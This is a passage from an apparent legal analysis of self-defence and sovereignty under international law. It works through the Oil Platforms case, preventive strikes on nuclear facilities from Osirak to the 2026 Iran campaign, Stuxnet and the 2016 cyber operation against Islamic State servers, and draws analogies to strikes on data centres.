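The United States said Iran used the platforms to track passing ships, relay messages for its navy, and base helicopters and small boats. Iran admitted to a limited military presence but said it was there to defend the platforms against Iraq. The judges were not convinced that the military activity at Reshadat was as significant as the United States claimed, and they had no evidence of any at Salman or Nasr. Even assuming the American account was correct, they could not find that the attacks were necessary.

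The United States had asked for a "measure of discretion" for a government that judges its own security needs in good faith. The judges refused, holding that necessity in self-defence is "strict and objective", so an honest belief that force is needed does not make it lawful. This standard is hard on governments that must decide within days, but if a government's own assessment were enough, the requirement would restrain only governments that admitted to acting in bad faith.

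The United States had repeatedly protested to Iran about mines and attacks on shipping, but there was no evidence that it had ever complained about military activity on the platforms. The judges also counted this against the United States, taking it as a sign that it had not considered attacking the platforms necessary. They did not require states always to complain first, but a government that protests for months about missile fire without mentioning the server hall it later bombs will face the same inference.

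The attacking state could answer that a complaint would have prompted the enemy to move its software, an argument the United States could not make about an oil platform. It would need to show that it kept silent for that reason, ideally with records from before the strike.

The justification for attacking R-4 had another weakness. Force is necessary only if hitting the particular target would help stop the attack on the defending state, and a navy that selects a platform because its ships are already nearby has not shown that it would. Neither has a pilot who destroys one server hall and drops a leftover bomb on the hall next door.

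The judges said the October 1987 attack might have been proportionate if it had been a necessary response to an armed attack by Iran. They refused to assess the April 1988 attacks on the platforms in isolation from the rest of Operation Praying Mantis, and held that neither the whole operation nor the platform attacks alone were a proportionate response to an unidentified party's mining of one ship, which killed no one.

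A state that bombs six data centres in a week should therefore expect a court to assess the strikes together, along with any others it carried out. The judges' reasoning on proportionality is harder to follow. They compared the response with the damage already done, although proportionality in self-defence is usually measured against the force needed to stop the attack. If more mines were on the way, the damage to one ship was a poor guide to how much force was needed to stop them.

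### The separate opinions and American criticism

The judges agreed less than the vote of fourteen to two suggests, because a single paragraph both ruled on self-defence and rejected Iran's claim. Higgins voted for the paragraph because it rejected the claim, but thought the finding on self-defence did not belong there. Simma would have upheld the claim, but voted for the paragraph because he wanted the Court to affirm the limits on force (*Separate Opinion of Judge Simma*, 2003).

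Higgins and Buergenthal both argued that the Court should not have ruled on self-defence, because the treaty's security exception was a defence and did not need to be considered when there was no breach. Buergenthal concluded that the ruling was not an authoritative statement of the law on the American attacks. Kooijmans (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Kooijmans*, likewise considered the exception irrelevant to the decision on Iran's claim. This is a strong objection to how the Court came to rule on self-defence, but it does not show that the Court misstated what self-defence requires.

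Buergenthal also thought the treaty called for a more lenient test, which was whether the United States had reasonable grounds for believing its measures were necessary. He would have weighed the evidence as a whole, including the trust that sailors in the Gulf placed in the publications that had blamed Iran. Higgins agreed that the Court should have applied the treaty's own words but saw no need to give the United States any margin of discretion.

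American critics have concentrated on the threshold for an armed attack. The State Department's legal adviser published a critique of the judgment without the usual disclaimer that the views were personal. The critique fits the long-standing American position that any unlawful use of force triggers the right of self-defence. An article in American Affairs complains more broadly that international courts leave democracies unable to answer low-level threats that gradually undermine their security. *The Oil Platforms Case* also finds the Court's treatment of self-defence inadequate. Von Carlowitz, who had been counsel for Iran, defends the judgment in *Interpreting Self-Defense Restrictively* as a restatement of the limits on force.

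The critics are right that a high threshold can favour an attacker who keeps each attack small and denies responsibility. But the events of 1987 also show why proof matters. Iran argued that Iraq had fired the missile to draw other countries into the war. If that was true, the United States attacked Iran for something Iraq had done.

Simma proposed letting the victim of a smaller attack respond immediately with proportionate military force, short of full self-defence. A warship could then fire back at a gunboat without anyone having to decide whether one gunboat's attack counted as an armed attack. The American attacks on the platforms did not meet even this more permissive test.

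### Whether an attack on a company is an attack on its home state

A ship's flag shows where it is registered, which need not be its owner's country. The *Sea Isle City* was a Kuwaiti tanker under the American flag. The *Texaco Caribbean*, which hit a mine in August 1987, had an American owner but did not fly the American flag. The judges held that an attack on the *Texaco Caribbean*, "whatever its ownership", was not in itself an attack on the United States. When they looked for further incidents before April 1988, they again considered only ships that flew the American flag. Rigaux (2003), in *Separate Opinion of Judge ad hoc Rigaux*, also cited the damaged vessels' non-American nationality in explaining why the United States lost its counter-claim against Iran.

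The platforms did not raise this problem because both they and their owner were Iranian. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 6 November 2003* (2003), the National Iranian Oil Company owned and operated them. A foreign-owned data centre is located in one country, but its owner belongs to another.

Applying the passage about flags to buildings is an inference, but a fairly secure one, because standing on a state's territory ties a building to that state more closely than an entry in a shipping register ties a ship. If a third country bombs an American company's data centre in the Gulf, the host state, rather than the United States, is the one that may have suffered an armed attack. Lawyers writing in Just Security accordingly describe Iran's 2026 strikes on Amazon's data centres as strikes on the territories of the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain.

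The owner's government might reply that the attacker chose the building because its owner was American. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* notes that hitting an American technology company can also impose costs on the US economy. A drone sent to a particular building is aimed more precisely than the missile that hit the *Sea Isle City*. But the judges treated the lack of precise aim as a further reason for doubt, and nothing in the judgment suggests that precise aim can replace the missing link of nationality. If losses to shareholders were enough, one strike on a multinational company could entitle several governments to use force, and a company could change which country would count as attacked by moving its headquarters.

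The words "in itself" leave some room for the owner's state to argue that it has been attacked. Its case is stronger if the servers belong to its armed forces or its soldiers are working in the building, because an attack on a state's forces abroad can be an attack on that state. Some governments also claim a right to use force to protect their citizens abroad. That claim is disputed, and it concerns people in danger, so it would do little to justify using force over an attack on an empty server hall.

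Otherwise the owner's state needs the host's cooperation, because it can join in collective self-defence only if the host regards itself as the victim of an armed attack and asks for help. In 1987 the United States did not claim collective self-defence on behalf of the other countries whose ships had been hit, so the judges considered only attacks on the United States itself. A host that wants to stay out of a war can decline to ask for help, even if the company has suffered large losses.

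The same reasoning applies if a state bombs a data centre in a neutral country because an enemy company owns it. The neutral country may have a right of self-defence if the strike is grave enough.

The company may have its own claim against the country that was bombed, for not protecting the building well enough. According to Leeds Beckett University (2026), investment treaties can oblige a host state to give foreign investors "full protection and security", and let them seek compensation before an international tribunal if it fails.

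## Strikes on nuclear facilities, 1981 to 2026

The United States defended its attacks on the Iranian oil platforms by citing a missile and a mine that had already hit ships. Israel and the United States have also attacked nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, where the weapon they feared did not yet exist. The attacks on nuclear facilities are the main examples of one state destroying another's capability before it becomes a weapon.

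Unlike anticipatory self-defence, preventive force targets a danger that is not yet imminent. Many governments accept anticipatory self-defence, but hardly any openly defend preventive force, so most of the argument is about what "imminent" means.

### Osirak, 1981, and the Syrian reactor, 2007

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was almost ready to start. Israel told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence because Iraq wanted to use the reactor to make a bomb. It said that an attack after Iraq had loaded the fuel would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

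Twelve days later the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 487 (1981)*, which strongly condemned the attack as a "clear violation" of the UN Charter. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have renounced nuclear weapons. It had also accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which testified that the inspections had been satisfactory. The Council considered Iraq entitled to redress but imposed no sanctions. It called on Israel, which had never joined the treaty, to open its own nuclear facilities to the IAEA.

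The United States voted for the resolution, and its ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, explained that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Just Security's *Assessing the U.S. Article 51 Letter for the Attack on Iran* also quotes a broader American objection, that there was no evidence Iraq had launched or was planning an attack, and that a state's capacity to destroy another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force".

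These two objections have different consequences for later cases. If Israel's only mistake was to give up on diplomacy too early, another state could lawfully bomb a reactor once talks had failed. The United States has since argued along these lines about Iran. If capability alone never justifies force, bombing a reactor on that ground would be unlawful even after talks had failed.

In September 2007 Israel destroyed a building in eastern Syria that the IAEA later concluded was very likely a nuclear reactor. This time few governments protested, and the Security Council did nothing. Syria complained that Israel had violated its airspace but denied building a reactor. Israel did not officially admit the attack until 2018.

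This silence is weak evidence that states had become more tolerant of such attacks, although some writers read it that way. Israel had offered no legal justification that other governments could accept or reject, and Syria did not want to draw attention to the building. Many governments may have been privately relieved at the result, but that does not mean they thought the attack was lawful.

### Three readings of imminence

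Lawyers read the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51 in three main ways, and the International Court of Justice has never chosen among them. In its Nicaragua judgment, the Court expressly declined to address imminent attacks because neither side had raised the issue.

#### No right to act first

On the strictest reading, a state may use force only once an attack is under way. Mary Ellen O'Connell, an American specialist in the law on the use of force, takes this position in AFP's *US President Trump's strikes on Iran breach international law* (2026), saying the UN Charter requires at least evidence that a significant attack is under way. An attack can be under way before anything explodes, so a state need not wait for missiles in flight to land.

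The main argument for this reading is the text, since "occurs" does not mean "threatens". A government that strikes first may also be wrong about what its enemy intended, and after the strike nobody can find out. The main objection is that this reading could require a small country to wait for an attack it might not survive.

The Osirak raid fails this test because Iraq was not attacking Israel in June 1981. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein tried to avoid this result by arguing that Iraq had been at war with Israel since 1948 and had never made peace, so the raid was part of that war. Israel and the United States later made a similar argument about Iran.

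#### An attack about to begin

Supporters of anticipatory self-defence argue that because Article 51 calls the right of self-defence "inherent", the Charter kept the older customary right, including Daniel Webster's conditions from the *Caroline* dispute. On this reading, a state may strike first if an attack is about to begin and only force can stop it. The usual example is an enemy fleet that has left port with orders to attack.

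The strike on Osirak also fails this test. The reactor had not yet been fuelled, and before Iraq could attack with a nuclear weapon, it would have had to run the reactor, produce and extract enough plutonium, build a bomb and decide to use it, which would have taken years. Israel could have used that time to press France to withhold the fuel, or the IAEA to tighten its inspections.

#### The last window to act

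The broadest reading that still requires imminence allows a state to use force if its enemy intends to attack and is able to, and this is the last opportunity to prevent the attack, even if the attack is some way off. The international lawyer Marko Milanovic, whose classification Middle East Eye sets out, calls this a causal rather than strictly temporal sense of imminence.

The best-known version comes from Bethlehem (2012), in *Principles Relevant to the Scope of a State’s Right of Self-Defense*. Daniel Bethlehem had been the British Foreign Office's chief legal adviser, and wanted to bring the public debate closer to discussions that governments had been having in private. Under these principles, whether an attack is imminent depends on all the circumstances, including:

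- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would be part of a continuing pattern of armed activity;
- how much harm it would probably do;
- whether there will be later opportunities to stop it with less incidental harm.

Israel's case for Osirak is strongest on the last of these factors. Bombing the reactor once it was running could have contaminated a large city, so June 1981 may have been the last opportunity to destroy it without that risk, though it was not the last opportunity to prevent a nuclear attack. The harm from such an attack would also have been enormous, but Israel had little evidence that one was probable. It could show that Iraq was hostile and was acquiring a reactor that might help it build a bomb, but it could not point to an Iraqi plan or decision to attack.

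Governments can easily blur this distinction, because every weapons programme has a point after which it becomes harder to destroy. If the prospect of passing that point is enough to justify a strike, the last-window reading in effect allows preventive force. The same would be true of a data centre under construction, which is easier to bomb before the operator has installed the chips and copied its models elsewhere.

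The principles also concern terrorist groups, as the article's full title makes clear. Such groups hide among civilians, strike without warning and are hard to deter. A state could lose its capital, army and population in a counter-attack, so the fact that it has acquired a weapon is weaker evidence that it will use it. Defenders of a broad reading reply that deterrence might fail, and that even one nuclear attack would be too many. That is a serious reason to worry about proliferation, but it applies to every new nuclear power, and the Charter gives the Security Council the job of dealing with such dangers.

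### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. It took control of the equipment that runs the centrifuges, which spin at high speed to enrich uranium, and ran them at speeds that damaged them. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimated that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than its usual breakdowns would explain.

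Iran had installed about 9,000 centrifuges at Natanz, according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Stuxnet put nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 then spinning out of action, according to a press account in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Iran continued to enrich uranium. Anonymous American officials have said that the United States and Israel were responsible for Stuxnet, but neither government has admitted responsibility.

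The first *Tallinn Manual*'s experts agreed unanimously that Stuxnet was an act of force, Michael Schmitt, who led the project, told The Washington Times (2013). They disagreed about whether its effects were serious enough to make it an armed attack. Their agreement on force is unsurprising, because the worm physically destroyed equipment. Malicious code that burned out the processors in a server hall would raise the same question of whether the damage was serious enough.

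If Stuxnet was a use of force but not an armed attack, the states behind it broke the Charter unless they had a right of self-defence. Iran, however, would have had no right to respond with force. The United States treats any use of force as an armed attack, so under its legal doctrine Iran would have been entitled to a necessary and proportionate military response. Iran did not claim such a right.

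Even though Stuxnet used code, a state justifying it as self-defence would have had to show that an Iranian attack was imminent. The operation killed nobody, which would help to show that it was proportionate. But proportionality only limits an existing right of self-defence, and Iran had no nuclear weapon with which to attack anyone.

### The strikes of June 2025

In spring 2025 the United States and Iran were negotiating over Iran's nuclear programme. *United States Bombs Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Galbraith, 2025) summarises American intelligence reports from around the start of the year. The reports suggested that Iran could turn its enriched uranium into weapons-grade material within days. They also concluded that Iran was at least a year from fitting a nuclear warhead to a ballistic missile and had not decided to build a weapon. On 12 June the IAEA's governing board found that Iran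 had broken its obligations to cooperate with inspectors.

Israel attacked the next day, hitting nuclear sites, military bases, commanders and scientists, and Iran fired missiles at Israel in return. On 22 June the United States joined the attack. American bombers dropped bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired missiles at a nuclear site near Isfahan. In response, Iran gave warning and then fired missiles at an American base in Qatar. A ceasefire followed.

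Israel told the Security Council that it had faced imminent Iranian attacks and that this was the "last window of opportunity to prevent Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons". The second claim applies a different test, because it is about Iran acquiring a weapon rather than attacking with one. According to the intelligence Galbraith describes, Iran still had to decide to build a bomb, build it, and decide to use it.

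An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an international association of Jewish lawyers, applies Bethlehem's factors and reaches the opposite conclusion. It cites years of violence by Iran and armed groups it supports, the catastrophic damage a nuclear attack would do, and the low likelihood of another chance to remove the threat with less harm to civilians. These arguments are stronger than those Israel had in 1981, because Iran had fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel in 2024. But Iran's willingness to use conventional missiles does not by itself show that it would have used a nuclear weapon against a country widely believed to have its own.

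#### The American letter of 27 June

The United States reported its strikes to the Council in the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i* (2025). It claimed to have acted in collective self-defence of Israel, to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium and end the threat that Iran would obtain and use a nuclear weapon. It said Iran had waged a campaign of armed attacks against Israel for almost 47 years, and that Israel's strikes of 13 June were the "latest stage of this international armed conflict". It added that peaceful measures had been exhausted because Iran had refused to negotiate in good faith.

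A state may use force to defend another state only if that state has a right to use force in self-defence. Galbraith points out that if Israel's attack on 13 June was unlawful, defending Israel could not make the US strikes lawful.

The former drafter writing in Just Security also notes that the United States did not say which armed attack had given Israel a right of self-defence. It mentioned the Iranian missile attacks of 2024, but those had followed Israeli attacks on Iranian officials and on leaders of Iran's allies. The missile attacks also had little connection with the target, since the United States described its action as directed solely at the nuclear programme. Even if they had given Israel a right of self-defence in 2024, destroying centrifuges eight months later would not have stopped missile attacks.

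The letter also contained no argument that an Iranian attack was imminent, although it dealt at length with Iran's hostility. The United States and Iran had planned a sixth round of talks for 15 June, two days after Israel attacked. In 2018, President Donald Trump had withdrawn the United States from an earlier agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme. That withdrawal makes it harder for the United States to say it had tried every alternative to force, though it does not prove that talks would have succeeded in 2025.

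The effect of the strikes is also disputed. Trump said they had obliterated Iran's main enrichment sites, but Galbraith cites assessments that Iran could recover within months. A delay of a few months might be decisive if an attack were weeks away, but it is a much weaker justification when the danger is years away, because the state that struck will probably have to bomb again.

### The campaign from 28 February 2026

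On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began a much larger campaign against Iran. Its opening strikes killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and it also targeted the country's armed forces, missile programme and nuclear sites. Nearly 2,000 people had died across the region by the end of March, according to *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force* (D'Alessandra, 2026).

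American officials gave different reasons for the strikes at different times, which D'Alessandra groups into protecting Iranian protesters, changing the regime, and self-defence. Changing another country's government by force has no legal basis, and most states reject humanitarian intervention without the Security Council's approval, so the legal case depended on self-defence.

Zee News' *Is the war launched by the United States and Israel against Iran* reports that the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said the United States had to strike first because it knew Israel was about to attack Iran, and Iran would then have hit American targets. The Iranian attack he described could have come within days. But it would have been a response to an Israeli attack that the United States might have prevented by refusing to support it. A state that can avoid a danger by restraining its ally will struggle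 to show that it had to use force against another country.

According to AFP, the White House relied instead on the "cumulative effect" of various threats and on the president's feeling, "based on fact", that Iran posed an imminent threat. The International Court of Justice had refused to defer to the United States' own judgment in this way in the oil platforms case.

#### The American letter of 10 March

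The United States gave its formal justification ten days after the campaign began, in the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026). It now claimed to be defending itself as well as Israel, and said it aimed to protect American forces, regional allies, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. It also said Iran had greatly expanded missile production since June 2025 to shield its efforts to rebuild its nuclear programme.

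The United States also argued that any assessment of imminence had to take account of decades of Iranian conduct. It listed the 1979 seizure of its Tehran embassy, bombings of American troops, Iran's support for Hamas, and more than 100 attacks on American personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024. It again said that peaceful measures had been exhausted.

Past conduct is relevant to imminence under Bethlehem's approach, because a state that has attacked repeatedly is more likely to attack again. But it cannot show that another attack is coming now. If hostility since 1979 were enough, the imminence requirement would have placed no limit on when the United States could lawfully attack Iran over the past 47 years.

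*An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026), by the same former drafter, replies to this letter. It argues that any right of self-defence arising from the embassy crisis expired long ago, and that the United States did not invoke the crisis even when it fought Iran at sea in 1987 and 1988. Attacks by armed groups that Iran supported would count as Iranian armed attacks only if international law attributed them to Iran, and the United States did not explain why they should be attributed to it. Arming such groups is not enough to make their attacks Iran's under the Nicaragua judgment.

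The critique also cites American officials. Shortly before the war, Rubio said that Iran was not enriching uranium but was trying to reach a point where it could. The director of the National Counterterrorism Center wrote in a resignation letter that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation". Omani mediators had expected technical talks to continue the following week. This evidence damages the American case because a state that uses force has to justify it, and the letter in which the United States did so contained no intelligence pointing to a planned attack.

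Other lawyers defended the campaign. Rosa Freedman, a law professor at the University of Reading, told DW that the strikes were lawful in the context of the UN's purposes and of Iran's threats and nuclear ambitions. Lawyers do consider a treaty's purposes when they interpret it, but one of the Charter's main purposes is to stop each state from deciding for itself when a neighbour is dangerous enough to attack, so an appeal to purpose can also support the stricter readings.

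Proportionality was also a problem. In June 2025 the United States could say that it had bombed three nuclear sites and stopped, but in 2026 it joined a campaign that killed Iran's head of state and continued for weeks. Stopping a planned missile attack might require strikes on launchers and command posts, but a campaign of that size would be difficult to justify as the minimum needed to stop an attack that nobody had identified.

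### The claim that a conflict was already under way

Both American letters described the strikes as the latest stage of an existing armed conflict. This argument is meant to avoid the question of imminence. A country repelling an invasion doesn't have to prove before each air raid that another enemy attack is imminent. If the United States and Israel were already lawfully at war with Iran, they could argue that they didn't have to prove this before each new round of strikes either.

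The Just Security critique traces the argument to Dinstein, who held that a state fighting a war of self-defence may continue until its enemy is no longer an effective military threat. Some lawyers accept that Israel and Iran were already in armed conflict before June 2025 and that Israel's right of self-defence followed from it. Galbraith writes that even these lawyers would require the new strikes to be necessary and proportionate, which was hard to show because of the time that had passed since Iran's last direct attack and the scale of Israel's operation.

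The critics' main reply is that the law of armed conflict is separate from the law of self-defence, so the existence of a conflict does not show which side had a right to use force. Russia has been in an armed conflict with Ukraine since 2014, but this did not make its full-scale invasion in 2022 lawful.

The facts also fit poorly with the American account. In June 2025 the United States described a conflict between Iran and Israel. By March 2026 it was treating that conflict as its own, although its direct part in the 2025 fighting had consisted mainly of bombing Iran. That fighting had ended in a ceasefire, and the defence secretary had announced the end of the "12-day war". The government also notified Congress of the 2026 campaign as a new use of force.

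A ceasefire does not always end a war, and a state that comes under fire again may resume its defence at once. But if a war is treated as continuing through months of quiet, a single exchange of fire could leave both countries, Iran as much as Israel, free to attack whenever they liked. A state could even start the conflict with an unlawful first strike, then use that conflict to justify the next strike.

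### State reactions and the state of the law

Governments have become less willing to condemn these strikes. In 1981 all fifteen members of the Security Council did so. At the Council's meeting on 22 June 2025, only Israel clearly supported the American bombing. According to the United Nations' *United States Bombing of Iran's Nuclear Facilities Marks 'Perilous Turn'*, Algeria, China, Iraq, Pakistan, Russia and Sierra Leone questioned or denied its legality, while the British representative said only that Britain had not taken part and that the priority was de-escalation. Russia and China called for a resolution condemning the attacks, but the Council never adopted one.

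States were similarly divided over the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) reports that Britain, France and Germany again stressed that they had not taken part, while Canada and Australia supported the United States in acting to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Finland, Norway and Colombia called the attack unlawful, according to Forbes Croatia's *Je li napad na Iran agresija ili opravdana intervencija?*, and Russia called it aggression. The Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect complains that few Council members condemned the attack as they did Iran's retaliation.

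Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, two Israeli law professors, suggested that the mild Western response might reflect wider dissatisfaction with the rules. They thought states could be moving towards a right of "self-preservation" against existential threats, which they would find highly problematic. In Just Security's *Aggression, Plain and Simple*, a group of critics replied that the United States and Israel had broken the existing rule without proposing a new one for all states. The critics doubted that even the two countries' supporters would accept such a right if an enemy invoked it.

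The critics have the better argument. Customary law changes when states generally act in a new way and accept it as lawful. Canada and Australia endorsed the aim of stopping an Iranian bomb without saying that the Charter permits preventive force. The United States did not say so either. It claimed self-defence, necessity, proportionality and the exhaustion of peaceful means, all of which belong to the existing law. In the Nicaragua judgment, the International Court of Justice held that a state that defends its conduct by appealing to exceptions within a rule confirms the rule, whether or not the conduct was justified.

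The lack of a Security Council resolution condemning the strikes proves little, because the United States can veto one. Allies' actions may reveal more than their statements. According to the former drafter in Just Security, Spain and, at first, Britain restricted military cooperation with the 2026 campaign to avoid complicity in a war they considered illegal.

The last-window reading has gained some support since 1981, and Britain, Australia and Israel have adopted versions of it. It is still a minority position, and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has long opposed any reinterpretation of Article 51. The reading also requires that an attack be probable, so accepting it would not by itself make the bombing of Osirak or the strikes of 2025 and 2026 lawful.

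Repeated strikes have therefore broken the law without changing it, although they have shown that a powerful state can break it with few diplomatic consequences. If the law allowed a state to destroy any capability that might one day threaten its existence, Iran could have used the same rule to bomb Israel's nuclear facilities. Anyone who cites these strikes as precedents for attacking AI hardware can show that governments have destroyed dangerous technology in advance, but not that states in general have accepted a right to do so.

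## The American cyber operation against Islamic State servers, 2016

In late 2016 the United States carried out Operation Glowing Symphony, which removed propaganda that the Islamic State, an armed group then holding parts of Iraq and Syria, kept on commercial servers around the world. The United States had no dispute with the countries hosting the servers, some of them allies, unlike the countries whose nuclear facilities it and Israel attacked, which they regarded as enemies. The host states had done nothing wrong, and officials in Washington argued for weeks about whether to tell them.

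### The operation and its results

The Islamic State, also called ISIS or ISIL, published battlefield videos, news and magazines online to attract recruits and money. It used ordinary commercial hosting services in many countries. US Cyber Command, which conducts the American military's cyber operations, set up a task force against the group in May 2016. *Joint Task Force ARES and Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* (Martelle, 2018) dates the operation's authorisation to 8 November 2016 and shows that the operation was still running in July 2017.

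The task force deleted files and locked the group's media staff out of their accounts. It also shut down the mobile app of Amaq, the group's news agency, and interrupted publication of Islamic State's most popular online magazine, according to CCDCOE's *Operation Glowing Symphony (2016)*. Public accounts describe no physical damage to the servers.

The Pentagon had listed about 35 countries outside Iraq and Syria that might be hosting Islamic State material. It notified about 15 of them and acted in only five or six, according to Nakashima (2017), *U.S. military cyber operation to attack ISIS last year sparked heated debate*, in the Washington Post. Nakashima does not name those five or six, or say whether all of them were among the 15. The government later released a notification plan, almost entirely blacked out, that lists Israeli and Dutch contacts.

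Cyber Command judged the operation a success, though its *USCYBERCOM 30-Day Assessment of Operation GLOWING SYMPHONY* claims modest results. It says the operation "imposed time and resource costs" on the group and that some of the effects were temporary. American intelligence officers were more sceptical, concluding at about the same time that the group had either restored the material or moved it to new servers.

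Outside researchers could not separate the effects of the operation from those of the ground war. Martelle cites a study that found Islamic State's English-language supporters were markedly less active on Twitter from November 2016. But Iraqi forces were then fighting to retake Mosul, and many of the group's cameramen and editors had been killed. One analyst told Nakashima that propaganda releases had begun to fall in mid-October, before the operation started.

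A short disruption can still be useful if it coincides with a battle, and Cyber Command had coordinated the operation with the Mosul offensive. But this usefulness would be a weak argument that force was necessary, because the group needed little time to move files to another country.

### The dispute over telling allies

The operation was supposed to start at the end of September. The heads of the CIA and the FBI, the director of national intelligence and the secretary of state argued that the United States had to notify the host countries, especially allies. They feared losing those countries' help with policing, intelligence and counterterrorism. One former official asked how Americans would react if an ally secretly did the same to servers in the United States.

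Defence Secretary Ashton Carter, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Cyber Command replied that the military's existing authority did not require notice. They expected no harmful side effects. They also warned that news of the operation could leak, which would alert the Islamic State and help other adversaries discover what Cyber Command could do.

Germany was the most sensitive case. Three years earlier, documents leaked by Edward Snowden had led to a row over American interception of Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone calls. Volz (2020), in *How a Military Cyber Operation to Disrupt Islamic State Spurred a Debate*, reports that the argument over notice reached cabinet level, and that at least one agency formally objected to the operation. Some of the disagreement was instead about whether to destroy accounts that intelligence agencies could learn from by watching. Frustration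 with the delay helped persuade the Trump administration to adopt rules in 2018 that required less consultation between agencies.

Both sides argued mainly about policy and what American law allowed the Pentagon to do. A president can authorise American personnel to alter data in Frankfurt, but that authorisation does not change Germany's rights. The existing armed conflict between the United States and the Islamic State did not change those rights either. A military board had confirmed that the group was a valid target, but that did not determine where the United States could attack it.

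### Whether deleting the material was a use of force

Under the scale-and-effects test, the deletions were almost certainly not a use of force. Removing videos and changing who can log in does not cause physical damage the way an explosion does, or the way Stuxnet did when it broke machines.

If the task force had deleted a hospital's records from the same server, the harm to patients could have amounted to force. Cyber Command's planners estimated that there would be no collateral effects, and the command assessed that the operation reached only approved targets.

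The ban on intervention does not fit the facts well either. It forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide freely, such as its choice of government or economic policy. Deleting a foreign armed group's files does not pressure the German government to do anything. The main legal objection is therefore sovereignty, the host state's authority over its own territory.

### Sovereignty as a rule or only a principle

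If sovereignty is a binding rule, a state can break international law by interfering with computers in another country, even without force or coercion. If it is only a principle, it explains why other rules exist, such as the bans on force and intervention, but a state cannot violate it separately. A cyber operation that breaks none of those other rules is then lawful, even if the host state never agreed to it.

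The United Kingdom is the clearest supporter of the second view. The UK government's *Application of international law to states' conduct in cyberspace* (2021) says that a prohibition must be clearly established in a treaty or custom, and that the general concept of sovereignty is not enough to support any cyber rule beyond non-intervention.

The American position has been less clear. On 10 November 2016, two days after the military authorised Glowing Symphony, the State Department's legal adviser said in a public speech, *International Law and Stability in Cyberspace* (Egan 2016), that remote operations on computers in another country were not automatically unlawful, especially if they had little or no effect there, but that some could be unlawful even below the level of force. The Pentagon then moved closer to the British view. *Respect for Sovereignty in Cyberspace* traces the apparent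 shift to a talk by Cyber Command's chief lawyer, Gary Corn, and a memorandum that the Pentagon's general counsel issued in January 2017. In a 2020 speech, published as *Some Considerations for Conducting Legal Reviews of U.S. Military Cyber Operations*, a later general counsel found too little state practice to show that customary law generally prohibits such remote operations.

Most governments that have taken a position treat sovereignty as a rule of international law. Gronke and Steinbrecher count Brazil, Estonia, France, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, Switzerland and Thailand among those that did so in the UN working group. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a 2026 survey of NATO's 32 members. By early 2026, 27 of them had a published position, either their own or one shared through the European Union, and most treated sovereignty as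 a rule.

These governments disagree about how much interference breaks the rule:

- The African Union's 2024 position recognises no minimum level of harm. Unauthorised access by a state to systems on another state's territory is enough.
- Germany said in 2021 that negligible physical effects, and loss of function below a certain level, do not by themselves violate territorial sovereignty.
- Most NATO members would probably regard physical damage or injury as a violation and trivial effects as lawful. They would judge everything between the two case by case.
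- Israel has doubts about the rule's reach. Schöndorf (2020), in *Israel’s perspective on Key Legal and Practical Issues*, pointed out that states do sometimes act against computers in other countries, and considered it unclear whether this violates territorial sovereignty.

The rule view is more persuasive on whether sovereignty binds at all. In the *Corfu Channel* case, the International Court held that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by sweeping mines, so states can clearly violate sovereignty outside cyberspace. The United Kingdom accepts in the same 2021 statement that international law applies to cyber operations "on the same basis" as to other conduct, so it has to explain why the obligation to respect sovereignty, unlike other obligations, needs separate proof before it applies to computers.

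Its best answer is that states constantly enter one another's networks to spy, and victims seldom call the intrusion itself illegal. *Sovereignty in the Age of Cyber* (2017), which Corn co-wrote, adds that the law must let states counter threats that arise online. But secret operations are poor evidence of customary law, because other governments cannot accept or reject conduct they do not know about.

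Each unauthorised operation in Glowing Symphony violated sovereignty under the strict African view, but none did under the British view. Germany was the ally that worried Washington most, though it published its position more than four years too late to guide American lawyers. Judged by its effects alone, the operation might well have fallen below the German threshold, because the deletions broke no machine and the only customer known to have suffered was the Islamic State. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that its experts could not agree on whether deleting data without physical or functional consequences violates sovereignty.

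A host state could make a stronger argument that does not depend on damage. The manual's experts also thought that a state violates sovereignty by taking over functions that belong only to the host government. Their example was a foreign police force that seizes control of criminals' servers without permission. Ordering illegal material off a server in Germany is a job for German police and courts. The United States could answer that it was fighting an armed group, not enforcing criminal law, but foreign officials would still have decided what could stay on a server under German jurisdiction.

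If the deletions were a breach, they would be hard to excuse. The United States could not justify them as a countermeasure, because the host states had broken no obligation. The United Kingdom believes that a state need not always give notice of countermeasures, since a warning could expose secret capabilities, but a countermeasure without notice must still respond to a breach by the state it targets. A plea of necessity would probably fail too, because the United States could have asked the German authorities to take the files down.

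### The claim that a host is unwilling or unable

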